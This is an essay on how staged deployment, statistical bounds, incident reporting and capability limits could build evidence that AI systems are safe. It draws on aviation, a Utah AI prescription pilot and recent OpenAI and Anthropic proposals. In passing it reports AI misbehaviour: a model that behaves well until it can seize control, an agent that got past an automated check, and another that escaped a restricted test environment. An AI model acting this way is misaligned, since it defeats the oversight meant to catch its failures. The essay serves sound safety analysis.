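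It is also hard to justify much prior confidence that a language model has no dangerous faults. Users keep finding prompts that get past safeguards, so the probability that a model has no faults open to misuse is close to zero. Bishop and colleagues suggest using the probability that the failure rate is below some tiny figure instead, which works as long as the operator predicts only a short way ahead. In their example, a developer is 80% confident that its car causes no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres and wants 90% confidence that testing will be accident-free. After one safe month with one car, the developer can run three cars for a month, and then nine for another month. That makes 13 vehicle-months, enough to support another 39, or 4.3 months with nine cars. The approximation holds for about the first 100 vehicle-months, so it can guide a pilot scheme but not a mass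 launch.

Finally, the formula assumes that a faulty system is equally likely to fail in every trial. A model that behaves well only until it has a real chance to take control would violate this assumption. No amount of safe operation before then can rule out such a model, and its failure could be irreversible.

### A prescription pilot in Utah

A state-approved pilot in Utah applies the same idea to medicine on a small scale (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, October 2026). Since 5 October, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, which the company says is a first in the United States. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

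If the physicians find no mistakes, the rule of three gives these bounds with 95% confidence:

- After 100 patients, the error rate is below about 3%.
- After 500 patients, it is below about 0.6%.

The first stage would miss many mediocre systems. An AI that gets one prescription in 100 wrong has a 37% chance of a clean record over 100 patients, but less than a 1% chance over 500. So it makes sense for the physicians to keep reviewing every decision well past the hundredth patient. The weekly sample adds evidence more slowly. If they check 20 prescriptions a week, they will need another 25 weeks to halve the bound on the error rate to 0.3%.

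These figures assume that the physicians notice every error. If they notice half, the bounds double to 6% and 1.2%. Physicians who see the AI's choice before making their own may also be inclined to agree with it, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did with Claude Code 86% of the time. Asking some physicians to prescribe without seeing the AI's choice and then comparing the results would test for this.

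The bounds also apply to the average error rate across all patients. Suppose that 2% of patients have a condition that makes one of the treatments unsuitable. A sample of 500 patients would include about ten of them, and even if all ten decisions were correct, the upper bound on the error rate for that group would still be 26%.

These numbers are tolerable because Nolla's AI is also restricted to a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, so most errors should be mild. A 0.6% error rate would be far too high for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. The clean record therefore supports more acne prescriptions, and perhaps lighter supervision of them, but not a longer list of drugs.

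### OpenAI's proposal for rising limits

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree to widen the range of AI itself in steps. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The proposal has two principles:

- The limits can rise as confidence in safety methods grows and as people themselves become more capable.
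- Before passing each threshold of capability, a developer must show that it has sufficient safeguards.

*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the reason for limits even if alignment succeeds: something far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". OpenAI would measure capability by perplexity and other evaluations.

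The test for passing the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can reliably track what a model is doing. This is a sensible place to start, because if nobody can tell when a model misbehaves, a clean record is very weak evidence of safety, and every later decision that relies on it is unsafe too. But monitorability may get worse as models improve. Pachocki has already said that reading models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable, so models could be held at the first threshold for a long time.

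Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Faisal adds that there is no timetable and no role for governments, and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures because they come from the company's own code.

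Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, more bluntly calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks the head of a leading AI company for worrying about a pace he helps set. Kaplan was more welcoming and offered to work on shared measures, despite his objections to a limit based on perplexity. Mowshowitz also considers it a good candidate for one measure among several.

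Downes's criticism of the current proposal is fair, but a limit can rise and still restrict what people do. The limit for twin-engine aircraft rose from 60 minutes to 180 and beyond, and at each stage an airline that had not qualified for the longer time could not fly the routes that required it. This worked because everyone knew the permitted time and the required engine shutdown rate, and the FAA could refuse permission. OpenAI has suggested a unit for the limit and a subject for the test, but it has not set a number for either or given anyone the power to refuse an increase.

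Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a rival plan a few hours earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators working within each company. The legislation would also slow frontier development and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more powerful versions of itself without human involvement. Unlike OpenAI's plan, Amodei's would give governments the power to refuse, although much of the detail is still only outlined.

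Landymore reports that Anthropic also acted on its own, delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and committing to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Two weeks can be long enough to find common problems. If staff ran 10,000 comparable sessions a day and saw no serious misbehaviour, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its rate at about 1 in 47,000. But the company could not observe a three-week task from start to finish in that time, and long tasks are where OpenAI's persistent model caused trouble.

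### Near misses and incident reports

Every step needs a record of what went wrong during the previous one. Serious accidents are too rare to provide that record, and the steps are meant to prevent them, so aviation also collects reports of near misses.

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. To fill this gap, the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes the names and has no power to punish anyone. The FAA generally waives penalties for people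 who promptly report an unintentional violation.

Airlines must report the more serious incidents, and Bishop and colleagues note that accident rates have fallen continuously over the decades these reporting schemes have operated. Aircraft and training also improved over that period, so reporting can't account for the whole decline. NASA also warns against using its voluntary reports to estimate how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many people didn't report it. Regulators instead calculate rates by counting events that crews can hardly overlook and must report, such as engine shutdowns, and dividing by the hours flown.

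Public records of AI failures mostly don't include how much the systems were used, so they can't show how often failures occur per use. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, relies largely on news stories that people submit, and the OECD runs a monitor that gathers news reports automatically. Suppose that reported incidents with agents double in a year while the use of agents grows fourfold. Reported incidents per use have halved, but the database shows only the doubling. The count would also rise if journalists became more interested in AI. These databases are useful for finding kinds of failure that a developer hasn't thought to test, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether agents are safe enough for wider use.

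Governments have begun to require reports from the largest developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the requirements in two American states, and Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains the European requirement.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Time allowed for a report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open | 72 hours |
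| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Duty applies since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California shortens its deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, fines reach $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027 and will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

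These laws should stop the largest companies from hiding a disaster, but they will produce few reports of near misses. Most of the events that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's persistent model openly explained what it was doing as it got past an automated check, so that episode might not have qualified. The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on actual harm.

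The size threshold may leave gaps too. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer. The law also counts reinforcement learning and other later training, which may bring some of these models within its scope. The EU uses a lower threshold, presuming systemic risk from 10²⁵ operations.

None of the three laws requires incident reports to state how much people had used the model. Developers already have that figure. If they published the number of agent sessions for each model, broken down by length and by what the agent was allowed to do, outsiders could calculate incident rates and see whether they fell before the next step. Both leading companies have moved partway toward this. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called in September for common measurements and protocols for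 reporting incidents. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk teams and have them report incidents. Amodei says the company has since begun working with such evaluators. He also welcomes a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House has agreed on with China.

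### When competitors will not wait

This approach assumes that companies are willing to wait for the evidence. A company that spends six months building up a record may lose customers to rivals that have released two new models in that time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". OpenAI makes the same argument for shared rules. It paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and says it did so "at a real competitive cost".

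Fast growth harms only some kinds of evidence. A popular product supplies trials faster than a cautious pilot, so its developer learns about common mistakes sooner. But growth harms evidence that takes time to gather however many users there are, such as evidence of how an agent handles a year's accounts. It also harms evidence about rare failures, which a company loses when it replaces the model. Competition also encourages companies to loosen supervision before anyone has checked the record.

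Amodei thinks competition can also spread safety practices. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, the company asks them to tell the employers they turned down. He says those employers then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a race to the top. He acknowledges that this works better for a company in the lead, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

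Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that this trade-off is worthwhile. He considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", so a race that raises other companies to those standards while they all hurry towards superintelligence may leave the world worse off. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. The recruitment effect is plausible for practices that rivals can copy with little sacrifice, but job applicants seem less likely to persuade a rival to delay its best model by six months.

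Airlines and aircraft makers competed fiercely too, and the fuel savings gave them a reason to want longer routes quickly. But the FAA would not let an airline get a 180-minute route by taking more risk than its rivals, so airlines had to compete by having engines that seldom stopped. A common threshold can therefore make companies compete over reliability, if they cannot operate without meeting it and outsiders can measure whether they do.

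AI companies do not yet face a threshold like that. The state laws require them to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but not to reach a particular failure rate before releasing their next model. Such a threshold is hard to set partly because nobody has found an equivalent of the engine shutdown, an event common enough to count, hard to conceal, and closely tied to the disaster people want to prevent. Agents' attempts to get around their restrictions might be a candidate if monitors caught nearly all of them.

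A national threshold would also leave foreign rivals free to continue. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he combines his call for a slower pace with export controls and talks with China. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with him about much else, accepts that American companies have enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That lead could allow a limited amount of waiting, and companies would have to decide which steps need it most. The accounting office can let a new model match invoices on its first day and learn from the errors, but it should wait much longer before giving the model the bank login, even if another office has already done so.
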